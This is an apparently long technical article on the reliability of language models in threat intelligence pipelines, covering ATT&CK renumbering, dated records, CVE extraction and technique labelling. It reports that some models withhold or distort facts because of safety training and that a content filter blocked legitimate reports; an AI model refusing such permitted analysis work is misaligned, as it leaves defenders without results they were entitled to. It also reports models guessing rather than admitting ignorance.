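An entry can leave the catalogue in three ways. MITRE revokes it if another entry replaces it, deprecates it if nothing does, and occasionally deletes it from the data. According to MITRE's *Relationship Types*, a revoked entry has the property "revoked" set to true and a "revoked-by" relationship that links it to its replacement, so a program can find the replacement automatically. A deprecated technique has no such link, so a person has to decide what to do with the old label. Deprecation can be temporary,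 since v20 restored a technique for mobile devices that had last appeared in v11.

The April 2026 release of ATT&CK, v19, caused more trouble than most. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it split the tactic Defense Evasion, a large group of techniques for avoiding or disabling security tools, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The technique "Disable or Modify Tools", which includes switching off an antivirus program, changed from T1562.001 to T1685. If a model's training ended before April, its training data includes years of reports with the old number and none with the new one, so it will tend to produce the old number unless the pipeline supplies the current list.

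The link from T1562.001 to T1685 makes this case easy to repair. The tactic numbers are harder because MITRE reused one. TA0005 used to mean Defense Evasion and now means Stealth, while Defense Impairment has the new number TA0112. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's monitoring software, warns that each stored alert keeps its own copy of the old label. A search for TA0005 therefore returns older alerts about disabled security tools and newer ones about hiding. Because TA0005 is valid in both versions, checking it against the current list does not show which meaning applies. Telling them apart requires a version number stored with the label.

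### How often models get dates and conflicts wrong

Meng and colleagues measured how often models fail when threat intelligence is outdated or contradictory. They tested 15 models on 28 tasks, such as identifying affected systems, building a timeline of an attack, naming the attacker, estimating the chance of exploitation and recommending a patch. The material came from four existing benchmarks and from sources such as the NVD, VirusTotal and vendors' bulletins. The tests included about 54,000 cases, some counted under more than one task.

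Eight of the models were general-purpose, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The other seven, which the study calls agents, were security models, including Foundation-Sec-8B and DeepHat. All 15 are more than a year old, and most of the specialised ones are small.

Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers looked for failures by scoring how closely each output resembled a reference text, such as an official advisory. They sorted the outputs into bands by similarity, and people inspected a few examples in each band to set the score ranges that counted as success or failure. A program applied these ranges to the rest, and people checked the borderline cases. They inspected less than 1.5 per cent of all cases by hand.

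People first drew up a list of failure types from a small sample. A language model assigned the remaining failures to these types or to "other", and people searched the failures marked "other" for new types until they found no more. Four models then classified each failure twice, the second time with access to one another's first answers. A person decided the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers, which were less than 1.8 per cent of the total.

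The result is a taxonomy of 15 failure types in three classes. The percentages are shares of the whole dataset, and one case can count under several types.

| Failure | General models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Spurious correlation** | **20.42%** | **11.64%** |
| Linking items only because one report names both | 4.62% | 3.54% |
| Treating a reused address or file hash as proof of a link | 2.77% | 0.85% |
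| Mistaking shared context, such as a region or a common tool, for a cause | 13.60% | 17.67% |
| Relying on too narrow a set of sources | 7.73% | 4.69% |
| Misreading the order or levels of an attack catalogue | 3.06% | 0.75% |
| **Contradictory knowledge** | **35.93%** | **26.35%** |
| Temporal contradiction | 17.53% | 9.66% |
| Conflicting reports | 25.44% | 18.77% |
| Confusing names or technical terms | 5.72% | 1.95% |
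| Losing detail between different data formats | 4.51% | 4.47% |
| Applying an outdated or mismatched standard | 2.68% | 0.91% |
| Withholding or distorting facts because of safety training | 12.51% | 2.36% |
| **Constrained generalisation** | **33.72%** | **31.05%** |
| Falling back on common attacks when the case is rare | 22.71% | 24.05% |
| Describing a new kind of attack as a familiar one | 22.26% | 28.26% |
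| Applying a memorised shortcut, such as one tool to one attacker | 2.92% | 18.14% |
| Overlooking which systems or industries a claim covers | 7.75% | 14.29% |

A temporal contradiction is an output whose dates or sequence of events disagree with the reference, such as when an advisory puts the first exploitation in June 2024 and the model gives 2022. The category therefore includes misread dates as well as outdated information. In cases of conflicting reports, sources disagree and the model picks the wrong version or combines them badly. For example, it may still give a phishing email as the cause after investigators have corrected it to a compromised supplier.

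The general models produced temporal contradictions in 17.53 per cent of cases, even though their instructions told them to use only the supplied material and to treat a given date as the limit of their knowledge. The security agents had a lower rate, 9.66 per cent, but did much worse in other respects, particularly by relying on memorised shortcuts. Choosing a specialised model therefore reduces some errors and increases others.

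These rates are rough estimates because text similarity is poor at detecting the errors that matter here, such as a wrong date. BLEU, one of the study's measures, counts the word sequences that an output shares with its reference. If the reference says "Attackers first exploited the flaw in 2024", an output that changes only the year to 2022 still shares most of its words, while a correct paraphrase may share few. The manual inspection reduces this problem but covers a small sample.

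For the sorting step, Meng and colleagues compared their results with human annotation and found almost the same totals, 13.86 against 13.98 per cent for temporal contradictions. Similar totals do not prove that the method and the annotators put the same cases in each category. The published figures are also inconsistent. Among the security agents, one type of spurious correlation accounts for 17.67 per cent, more than the 11.64 per cent given for its whole class, so the class totals cannot be the share of cases with at least one failure of that class.

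### Better retrieval or better instructions

For each failure type, the researchers designed one remedy that changes the model's input and another that changes what the model must do with it.

The retrieval step addresses temporal contradictions by ranking recent and corroborated documents higher, arranging them in chronological order and marking each with the date for which it holds. The instructions tell the model to prefer newer evidence unless it is clearly weaker, in which case the model should present both versions with their dates and explain the disagreement. For conflicting reports, the retrieval step groups passages that agree, so the model receives two or three coherent accounts instead of one mixed list. The model then has to summarise who claims what, and may either choose one account and justify the choice, or decline to choose and list the evidence that would settle the matter.

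| Failure | Models | Before | Retrieval changes only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal contradiction | General | 17.53% | 4.25% | 10.45% | 2.55% |
| | Security | 9.66% | 2.15% | 6.89% | 1.55% |
| Conflicting reports | General | 25.44% | 6.82% | 14.56% | 4.15% |
| | Security | 18.77% | 5.12% | 10.45% | 3.45% |
| New attack described as a familiar one | General | 22.26% | 19.56% | 11.45% | 7.85% |
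| | Security | 28.26% | 24.12% | 14.56% | 11.25% |

The retrieval changes helped far more than the instructions with outdated and conflicting records. A model told to prefer newer evidence can't do so if the passages have no dates. For unfamiliar attacks, more documents helped little, while instructions to state what is unknown and offer only cautious hypotheses roughly halved the failures. A team that mainly struggles with outdated or conflicting records, and has time for only one change, should add dates to its retrieved passages.

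The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The researchers derived the remedies from the failures they found and appear to have measured them on the same dataset, so the gains could be smaller on new reports. The remedies also let the model abstain, which avoids an error without supplying an answer, and the published rates do not show how often this happened. The researchers also tested a counterfactual consistency check, which alters irrelevant details to see whether the answer changes.

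### Several dates for every claim

The remedies depend on dates, and one date per record is not enough. For the corrected fix to CVE-A, a pipeline could store:

```json
{
  "claim": "CVE-A fixed in version 4.3",
  "source": "vendor bulletin",
  "true_from": "2026-03-19",
  "source_published": "2026-03-12",
  "source_modified": "2026-03-19",
  "fetched": "2026-03-20",
  "last_checked": "2026-04-02",
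  "check_again_by": "2026-04-09",
  "replaces": "CVE-A fixed in version 4.2"
}
```

If the live page was modified after the fetch date in the record, the index holds an old copy. Recording the date from which a claim is true helps prevent the March break-in from being dated to June because an article about it appeared then. An ATT&CK label also needs its catalogue version, such as 20.1. The pipeline keeps the old claim about version 4.2 and gives it an end date, so someone can later work out why the team installed that version on 15 March.

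How long a claim remains usable depends on the kind of fact it states. The intervals below are starting points for a team to adjust, since nobody has established the best values.

| Type of fact | When to check again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation status | Every day, in the KEV catalogue | The shortest federal patching deadline is three days |
| Fixed version | When the bulletin changes, and just before installation | Vendors withdraw and replace patches |
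| Severity score and product list | When the CVE record changes | NIST no longer reanalyses every change |
| An attacker's IP address | After a few days or weeks | The address may pass to an innocent customer |
| ATT&CK label | At each new version | MITRE revokes and renumbers entries |
| Role of a flaw in a past break-in | When the investigator publishes a correction | The event is over, but the account of it may change |

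An expired claim may still be true, so the pipeline should keep it but stop programs from acting on it until a new check confirms it. Checking everything daily would be wasteful with more than 100,000 new CVE records a year, but a team can limit the frequent checks to software it runs.

Ranking needs dates as well. A retrieval system normally orders passages by their similarity to the question, and the two editions of the vendor's bulletin are almost identical. One common solution multiplies similarity by a factor that shrinks with age:

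score = similarity × 0.5^(age / half-life)

Suppose the old edition has a similarity of 0.90 and is 90 days old, and the new one has a similarity of 0.88 and is one day old. With a half-life of 30 days, the old edition scores 0.90 × 0.125 = 0.11 and the new one scores 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.86. This order is right for the question "which version fixes CVE-A?", but for "how did the attackers get in?" the same formula would rank the original incident report below a recent newsletter that only mentions the incident. The half-life therefore has to depend on the type of fact, and the pipeline should switch off the decay factor for past events.

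### Keeping both sides of a disagreement

Sources will still contradict one another after the pipeline has removed outdated copies. Meng and colleagues describe two reports on the same suspicious logins to a server that manages a Windows network. One report attributed the logins to an attempt to exploit the Zerologon vulnerability, the other to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen elsewhere. The pipeline combined details from both into a single incident that matched neither report. A defender who acted on it could have patched the server but left the stolen passwords in use, or changed the passwords but left the server unpatched.

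The record should instead contain both claims, each with its source and dates, and note what evidence would decide between them, which in this case might be the server's logs. Until the conflict is resolved, any program that needs one definite answer should receive "disputed".

Some sources seem to contradict each other because they address different questions. After the Hafnium attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories presented the patches as a complete remedy, while others warned that web shells (hidden scripts that let attackers return) survived patching. A pipeline using the model Qwen gave false assurance when it retrieved the first group. The two groups were partly addressing different questions, since a patch can close the original hole without removing an intruder who is already inside. A record can hold both answers if it has separate fields for "flaw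 fixed" and "intruder removed" instead of a single "mitigated" field.

Combining verdicts into a score also hides disagreements. Ali and colleagues submitted 600 technical traces of attacks, such as addresses and file hashes, to three intelligence platforms and calculated a weighted verdict on whether each was malicious. The combined verdict agreed with AlienVault's in 87.4 per cent of cases, with VirusTotal's in 79.4 per cent and with MetaDefender's in only 39.6 per cent. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so MetaDefender could have been right in some of the cases where it alone disagreed. If the pipeline stores only "malicious", an analyst checking why a firewall blocked a customer's address cannot see that one platform disagreed.

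### When the newest source is wrong

Preferring the newest information is reasonable for two editions of the same vendor's bulletin, but it can fail badly across different sources. The 54 invented vulnerabilities that Constantin and others reported in the summer were newer than SQLite's own list of flaws, so a pipeline that ranked by date alone would have put them first. An attacker who knows that a pipeline ranks this way can get false information ranked first just by publishing it after the other sources.

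A recent document may also contain old information. A June newsletter that repeats the March report will recommend version 4.2 if its author didn't check the vendor's corrected bulletin. Administrative changes can also give old records a new date. In April, NIST assigned new status labels to a large number of records in batches over two weeks, without learning anything new about the flaws. If a pipeline treats any such change as new evidence, it can move thousands of old descriptions to the top of its results.

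A later source may also be less well informed. The company that investigated the logistics break-in had the server's logs, but a commentator who wrote two months later that the attackers "probably" used CVE-B did not. The pipeline should compare dates only between sources that are similarly authoritative on the claim. If a weaker source contradicts a stronger one, that is a reason to check the claim again, but the stronger source's version should stay in the record until somebody has done so.

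## Extracting the right facts from a full report

Once the pipeline has a current report from a good source, the model has to pick out the facts that belong in the record. On full-length reports, models more often attach a real name or number from the text to the wrong incident than make one up.

### Memory and supplied text

A model can fill a field from the document the pipeline supplies or from what it learned in training. The output looks the same either way, but values drawn from training are far less reliable.

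*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, with and without a full report. When the models had to list the vulnerabilities exploited in a report they were given, they found 87 to 90 per cent of the correct CVE numbers. When they received only the name and a short description of a hacking group, they found 6 to 17 per cent of the vulnerabilities the group had used, and 79 to 90 per cent of the numbers they gave were wrong. The tasks are not quite equivalent, because a group's whole history contains more vulnerabilities than a single report, but that hardly explains so large a gap. The models did better on broad facts, naming the group's home country correctly in 70 to 78 per cent of cases, probably because many articles mention a group's country while few connect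 the group with a particular CVE number.

Current models know more, but many still guess when they don't know the answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, its own set of 3,000 open questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it did not know. On Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra had rates of 55 and 59 per cent at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

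If two models each answer 68 of 100 questions correctly, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, each has 32 left. A model that answers 59 per cent of those wrongly, instead of declining to answer, gives about 19 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 4 per cent gives about one. Knowing more does not prevent guessing, since GPT-6.2 Astra guessed despite giving the second-highest number of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2.

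AA-Omniscience has no section on security, so these rates do not show how often a current model invents a CVE number. The test also does not show whether a model that answers "I don't know" in a quiz will leave a field empty when a report lacks the answer. A team can test that directly by giving the model reports with a fact removed.

A model sometimes answers correctly from memory when the report doesn't contain the answer. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, found seven reports that don't include the name of the group responsible. Five of them concern the Gamaredon group but use the codename "Operation Armageddon". A model that returns "Gamaredon" for these is right, but nobody can confirm that from the text. It is safer to have the model extract the codename and the pipeline look up the group in a maintained list of aliases. The record can then cite the report for the codename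 and the list for the group.

### Why short excerpts gave better results

Several earlier papers reported that language models extracted threat intelligence with a precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but their test inputs were only 18 to 106 words long. Mezzi and colleagues instead used a public collection of 350 reports, which averaged 3,009 words and ran to 21,569 at the longest. The reports cover the campaigns of 86 groups between 2008 and 2020 and come from a range of publishers, from security companies to hobby bloggers. People curated the answer key by hand.

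The prompt gave each model the role of intelligence analyst, the steps to follow, a JSON format and a list of permitted attack vectors (the ways attackers get into a system). With no worked examples in the prompt, the three models scored as follows.

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group responsible | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
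| CVE numbers exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

Each report has one group and one campaign, so a wrong answer counts as both a false entry and an omission, and precision equals recall. A campaign counts as correct only if the group and the start date are both right. The model therefore named the right group but gave the wrong date in 12 to 15 of every 100 reports. The models missed at least one in ten vulnerabilities, and about three in ten of the vulnerability numbers they returned were wrong.

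Mezzi and colleagues attribute the errors to the other material in a full report. A 20-word sentence usually concerns a single attack, but a full report may also describe the group's earlier campaigns and other groups that use the same methods. In one of their examples, a model extracted every item correctly from a paragraph but returned more than one group and start date when given the whole report. A full report can also seem to contradict itself. In a report on the group APT37, one passage lists the attack vector as unknown, although the report as a whole shows that the attackers sent links in targeted emails.

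This explanation is plausible, but the earlier papers also used different models, texts and types of item, which may account for some of the difference. A better test of length would give one model the same facts in an excerpt and in the full report, across many reports.

Mezzi and colleagues also conclude that neither worked examples in the prompt nor fine-tuning (further training on labelled reports) helps much, but their figures are more mixed. Worked examples raised the F1 for CVE numbers in all three models, from 0.76–0.80 to 0.81–0.85, but lowered it for groups. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered its recall for CVE numbers from 0.90 to 0.63. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores for every item, which is unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error. A team that mainly needs CVE numbers could reasonably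 start by adding a few examples to its prompt.

### Fifteen CVE numbers in place of one or two

In October 2026, Qian returned to the same collection with three newer models: two cheap ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which Qian calls a flagship. The models had to extract groups, CVE numbers and the techniques that attackers used to get in. Across all the reports, they found 81 to 99 per cent of the items in the answer key, but their precision was only 0.03 to 0.34. On the 93 reports that Qian set aside for testing, the two cheap models scored as follows.

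| Item | GLM precision | GLM recall | DeepSeek precision | DeepSeek recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| CVE numbers | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Entry techniques | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on CVE numbers, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.90. Qian concludes that a more expensive model does not solve the problem. That goes too far, because Qian did not test a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which cost five times as much as GPT-6.1-Sol according to Artificial Analysis.

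Simple arithmetic explains most of the low precision for CVE numbers. GLM returned an average of 15.1 per report, and according to Qian the key contains at most two. Even if both are among the 15, precision cannot exceed

2 / 15.1 = 0.13.

If the key has one number, the limit is 1 / 15.1 = 0.066, almost exactly GLM's score. An analyst who opened such a record would find about one vulnerability from the key and 14 others. Mezzi and colleagues report up to six vulnerabilities for a single campaign in this collection, so Qian's maximum of two may apply only to the test reports. For a campaign with six, the limit would be 0.40.

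The newer models' precision for CVE numbers is about a tenth that of the 2024 models, but the newer models are not ten times worse. Qian attributes the difference to stricter matching in the earlier study, which scored only the main items. Qian's method counts everything a model returns, but its answer key contains only the main items, so each additional number lowers the score.

Extra items do more damage once the pipeline links them. In a STIX record, each unwanted CVE number can become a relationship between the group and a vulnerability it supposedly exploits. When Qian compared such relationships with the answer key, GPT-6.1-Sol had a precision of 0.05 for vulnerabilities, meaning that about 5% of its links were correct. A planner that followed these links would treat nearly every vulnerability in the report as one the group exploits.

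### Where the extra items come from

Qian first had a program search each report for the CVE numbers that a model had wrongly extracted. The program found between 99.7 and 99.8 per cent of them in the text, so the models had invented almost none. The search could not show why the numbers were wrong.

Qian sampled 360 extracted items of all three types from the two cheap models. Two other AI models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, judged whether the report mentioned each item, whether the item belonged to the incident, and whether the extracting model had linked it correctly. A third AI model settled the clear disagreements. Qian deliberately included every unsupported item that the search had found, so the percentages below are weighted to correct for their overrepresentation.

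| What the item was | Share of all extracted items | Share of items scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| Relevant to the incident but missing from the key | 19.9% | 22.8% |
| Relevant and in the key | 10.0% | |
| In the key but judged irrelevant | 2.7% | |
| No support in the report | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Unresolved | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Relevant but wrongly linked | 0.2% | 0.2% |

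Qian presents the first column as shares of the errors, but its figures add up to 100 per cent only if the correct items are included. The last column gives the shares recalculated without the 12.7 per cent of items that matched the key. In both columns, background mentions are by far the largest group and fabrications are rare.

In the invented report about the logistics company, CVE-B and CVE-C are mentioned only as background. PowerShell was part of the break-in, but an answer key that lists only ways of getting in would omit it.

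A model can copy the numbers of CVE-B and CVE-C correctly and still be wrong to list them as vulnerabilities exploited in the break-in. CVE-B is the easier mistake to make, because the report says that the group used it and only the words "against other companies in 2023" exclude it. In a 3,000-word report, those words might be in a heading two pages before the paragraph that gives the CVE number and describes the exploit in detail.

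Meng and colleagues similarly argue that, in threat intelligence generally, mixed and changing evidence causes more trouble than models' tendency to hallucinate. Telling a model not to invent anything does little about CVE-B, because the model did not invent it.

### How much fabrication remains

The finding that fabrication is rare is most reliable for CVE numbers, because a text search can show whether a number appears in the report. The finding that most errors are background mentions depends more on judgement.

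Part of the apparent error arises because the answer key lists only the main items for each campaign. Counting other relevant items as correct raises the share of extracted items that are right from 12.7 to 32.6 per cent, which still leaves about two in three wrong.

AI models labelled the items for relevance, and people have not yet checked the labels, though Qian plans a human check of a sample. The two annotators' agreement was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With borderline cases included, it was 0.68. Both annotators could still make the same mistake, and at least one of the models Qian tested was poor at this kind of judgement. When DeepSeek reviewed its own output, it labelled 92.5 per cent of the wrongly extracted items that appeared in the text as related to the event, almost the same share as for the correct items.

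The collection is also old, ending around 2021. The models may have seen many of the reports, or articles about the same attacks, in training, which could have reduced the number of fabrications. Qian therefore also tested 30 reports from 2022 to 2025. Background mentions were again the most common error, at 51.2 per cent, but the annotators agreed less often, with a kappa of 0.53 even without the borderline cases.

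Models may fabricate other fields more often than CVE numbers, which have a fixed format and are easy to copy. Depending on the model and type of item, Qian's search found no support for up to 11.2 per cent of the output. Qian did not test start dates, product versions or fixed versions. The wrong dates in the earlier study suggest that such fields need their own test, although the model may have copied some of those dates from other campaigns rather than fabricated them.

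The sentences that models cite as evidence are another weak point. Qian checked whether the cited sentences supported the extracted items, and at the strictest setting they did so in only 24 to 40 per cent of cases. Many failures came from differences in wording. For example, a model might return the standard name "Spearphishing Link" where the report has "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". The item is reasonable, but a program that looks for its name in the cited sentence will not find it.

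Even rare fabrications add up in a large pipeline. GLM returned about 14 wrong CVE numbers per report, and 0.2 per cent of its wrong numbers were not in the text. That is

14 × 0.002 = 0.028

per report, or one in about 35 reports. A pipeline that processes 100 reports a day would store roughly three such numbers daily. With so many CVE numbers in use, an invented one may well belong to a real flaw in another product, and someone could end up patching that product for no reason. Fortunately, these are the cheapest errors to catch, because a text search finds them in a fraction of a second. The same search accepts nearly all of the other wrong numbers, so most of the effort should go into working out what each item has to do with the incident.

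### What the repairs achieved

Qian tried several ways of improving extraction with the two cheap models:

- **Retrieval within the report.** The model receives one part of the report together with passages from elsewhere in the same report that share its keywords. This could supply a distant heading or date without adding outside knowledge.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** Before returning the record, the model writes up to five bullet points that cite the sentences supporting its answer.
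- **Main items only.** The instructions ask for the main group, vulnerability and technique of the incident instead of everything in the text.
- **A limit of three.** The model may return no more than three items of each type.

The table shows how each method changed an averaged form of the F1 score. The retrieval figures are for three added passages.

| Method | Model | Groups | CVE numbers | Entry techniques |
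|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval within the report | DeepSeek | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| | GLM | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| | GLM | +0.13 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Main items only | DeepSeek | +0.11 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| | GLM | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Limit of three | DeepSeek | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| | GLM | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

Identification of groups improved most, particularly when the model had to name only the main one. This makes sense because a report usually concerns one group and often names it in the title or opening paragraph. GLM's gain of 0.17 is the only one where the new 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely above the original prompt's. The published intervals for DeepSeek's gain of 0.11 overlap slightly, although Qian states that this gain also meets the standard.

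For entry techniques, every method helped GLM and hurt DeepSeek. A prompt that works with one model may therefore worsen another's results, so a team has to repeat the test when it changes models.

None of the methods improved the extraction of CVE numbers much, and F1 stayed between 0.21 and 0.24. Extra passages and reasoning gave the models more context, but they apparently could not use it to tell the main vulnerability from the others. The limit of three raised DeepSeek's precision for CVE numbers from 0.06 to 0.38. The average F1 hardly changed, however, so Qian regards the limit as reducing the quantity without correcting the selection. The limit would still save an analyst time, but a fixed limit is dangerous in an automatic pipeline. If attackers used six vulnerabilities, at least three would be missing from the record, and the record would not show that they had been left out.

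In these tests, one vendor's content filter also blocked 15 reports, apparently because descriptions of attacks resemble requests for help with them. If the pipeline stores an empty list for a blocked report, the report will appear to contain no vulnerabilities. The pipeline should instead mark the report as unprocessed and send it to another model or a person.

### Asking for the role of each vulnerability

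Since models find most of the right CVE numbers but keep too many others, a pipeline can separate finding them from judging them. A pattern-matching program first collects every CVE number in the report. It has to allow for damaged hyphens in PDF files and for the old prefix "CAN-", both of which Qian encountered. The model then receives the full report with this list and assigns a role to each number. For CVE-B, it should return:

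```json
{
  "cve": "CVE-B",
  "role": "used by the same group elsewhere",
  "incident_date": "2023",
  "evidence": "The same group used CVE-B, a flaw in a VPN gateway, against other companies in 2023"
}
```

The other permitted roles could be "exploited in this incident", "used by another group", "mentioned only" and "unclear". The prompt should include an example of each, because worked examples improved the results for CVE numbers in the study by Mezzi and colleagues. The model needs the full report for this step, since a single sentence may not show which campaign it describes.

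Neither study tested this design, and the model can still choose the wrong role. But it cannot add a number that isn't on the list, and background items stay available for other uses. For example, a team studying the group's history needs CVE-B, and the file-transfer server's administrator needs to know about the patch for CVE-C. If the model wrongly assigns CVE-B to the March break-in, a reviewer can see the mistake by comparing the role with the quoted sentence, without reading the whole report.

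## Assigning ATT&CK techniques to described behaviour

Matching a described behaviour to an ATT&CK technique takes interpretation, and people find it difficult too. In a survey for *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), 10 of 18 practitioners called it a recurring challenge.

### One sentence with two techniques

Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, give an example typical of incident reports. A macro, a small program inside an office document, drops a VBScript file, which starts PowerShell, which downloads another module. The correct labels are T1059, for running commands through a script interpreter, and T1105 (Ingress Tool Transfer), for bringing files into the victim's systems from outside. A model that returns only T1059 misses one of the two. Of the sentences in their dataset that describe at least one technique,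 40 per cent describe two or more, and the maximum is nine.

An annotator could also add T1204 (User Execution), since somebody probably opened the document. The sentence doesn't mention that person, so the choice depends on the annotators' rule for implied steps. The number of labels also depends on whether annotators use sub-techniques. T1059's sub-techniques include T1059.001 for PowerShell and T1059.005 for Visual Basic, so the same sentence has two labels without sub-techniques and three with them.

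Some technique definitions overlap. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The adversary acquired administrative credentials from the server." One expert might choose T1003, for extracting passwords from a computer's memory, and another T1552, for finding passwords in an insecure place. The sentence doesn't give enough detail to decide between them. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, T1112 and T1547.001. Both can involve changing the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, but T1547.001 applies when the change makes a program start automatically. Even an expert may need to read more than one sentence to find out the purpose of the change.

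Other techniques can be identified only by combining several details. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a report on the njRAT worm, which contacts an internet domain through port 1177. The right label is T1571 (Non-Standard Port), but a model has to recognise that the worm receives its orders over this connection. Models can also infer too much. One extraction program inferred from a remark about a malicious file arriving on the system that the attackers had emailed it as an attachment, although, according to the report, nobody knows how the file arrived.

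### How far experts agree

Ryan and colleagues had two people label the reports, and the two annotators' agreement averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa. Agreement exceeded 0.7 for only 65 of the 114 techniques they found. Each annotator labelled a different half of the reports, and they compared their judgements on samples, so the reference labels for most sentences reflect one person's judgement.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTPRINT*, reached a kappa of 0.76 with three trained annotators and a 20-page guide. They found three common reasons for the remaining disagreements:

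- A sentence described two actions, and the annotators differed on which was the main one.
- A sentence implied a technique without naming it.
- A sentence made the attackers' goal clear, such as stealing data, but gave no method. Some annotators chose the likeliest technique and others left the sentence unlabelled.

Agreement can be much lower. Meng, Jiang and colleagues report that two annotators of AnnoCTR, a widely used collection of reports, reached an F1 of only 0.54 on the techniques they found in the same documents. They also cite *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024), which compared how three vendors' security products labelled identical threats. For 51 per cent of the malicious items that the products had in common, the vendors' technique labels did not match at all.

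A model's F1 therefore partly measures how closely it follows the annotators' labelling habits. On AnnoCTR, a score of about 0.54 would mean that the model agreed with one annotator as well as the other annotator did.

### Seven open models on 2,076 sentences

Ryan and colleagues took their sentences from 83 reports that The DFIR Report, a publisher of detailed incident analyses, issued between 2020 and 2025. They mainly used the summary sections, which contain fewer raw logs. Of the 2,076 sentences, 1,281 describe at least one technique and 795 describe none, so the test also measures how often a model assigns a technique to a sentence that describes none.

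Seven open models with 8 billion to 236 billion parameters were tested on assigning ATT&CK techniques, with different numbers of worked examples, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and at different levels of output randomness. The best combination was DeepSeek-V2.5, the largest model, with three examples and step-by-step reasoning, which had an F1 of 0.22. Its precision was 0.21, so about four in five of its labels were wrong, and its recall was 0.23, so it missed more than three quarters of the correct ones.

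Gemma 3 12B assigned too many labels, and only about one in ten was right. GPT-OSS 20B assigned so few that it never found more than 4 per cent of the techniques. Larger models generally did better, but changing the prompt made no statistically significant difference overall.

Every prompt listed all 211 techniques, without sub-techniques, to keep the models from producing technique numbers that don't exist. A wrong label is therefore usually a real technique attached to the wrong behaviour, so looking it up in ATT&CK won't reveal the error. Ryan and colleagues describe some errors of this kind.

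| What the sentence describes | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers "staged" ransomware on each computer | Ingress Tool Transfer | Data Staged, for gathering stolen data before sending it out |
| A step that probably served to evade detection of command-line execution | None | Hijack Execution Flow |
| A tool turns off Windows Defender through a policy setting | Impair Defenses, Domain Policy Modification | Modify Registry, System Binary Proxy Execution |
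| An email link leads to the download of a program | Phishing, User Execution | None |

The models apparently matched words instead of behaviour, since "staged" and "execution" appear in the names of the wrong techniques they chose. In the email link example, DeepSeek-V2.5 had to combine the message, the click and the download, and it returned nothing.

These results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2.5 date from 2024, and the researchers ran every model in a compressed 4-bit form, which can reduce accuracy. The models also received only one sentence at a time, although the detail needed to identify the technique is often elsewhere in the report. The labels come from version 17.1 of ATT&CK, which predates the April 2026 renumbering.

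Newer models do better on single sentences but still make many mistakes. Meng, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on sentences from real reports, and it chose the correct technique out of 121 for 48 per cent of them. None of the studies discussed here tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Giving the model definitions

One remedy is to give the model the official definitions. Ryan and colleagues built a retrieval system that adds the five most relevant definitions for each sentence to the prompt. With retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for DeepSeek without it. The researchers caution that this comparison also reflects differences in model size and reasoning. However, Llama's own best score without retrieval was 0.21, so its size does not explain the gain.

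Retrieval mainly improved recall, which rose to 0.41, while precision was still only 0.27. She and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o on whole reports, where retrieval raised recall from 0.19 to 0.42 and lowered precision from 0.21 to 0.19. On the njRAT report, retrieval raised the number of wrong labels from 3 to 12. A retrieved entry defines a technique in general terms, but the model tends to treat the entry as evidence that the attackers used the technique.

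Definitions also seldom explain how to tell similar techniques apart. Meng, Jiang and colleagues therefore had a model write 7,794 short notes from labelled sentences and the official definitions. Each note describes a confusing situation and the feature that determines which technique applies. For example, if malware creates a startup item, T1547 applies when it changes system settings so that a program starts automatically, and T1059 applies when a script interpreter creates the item.

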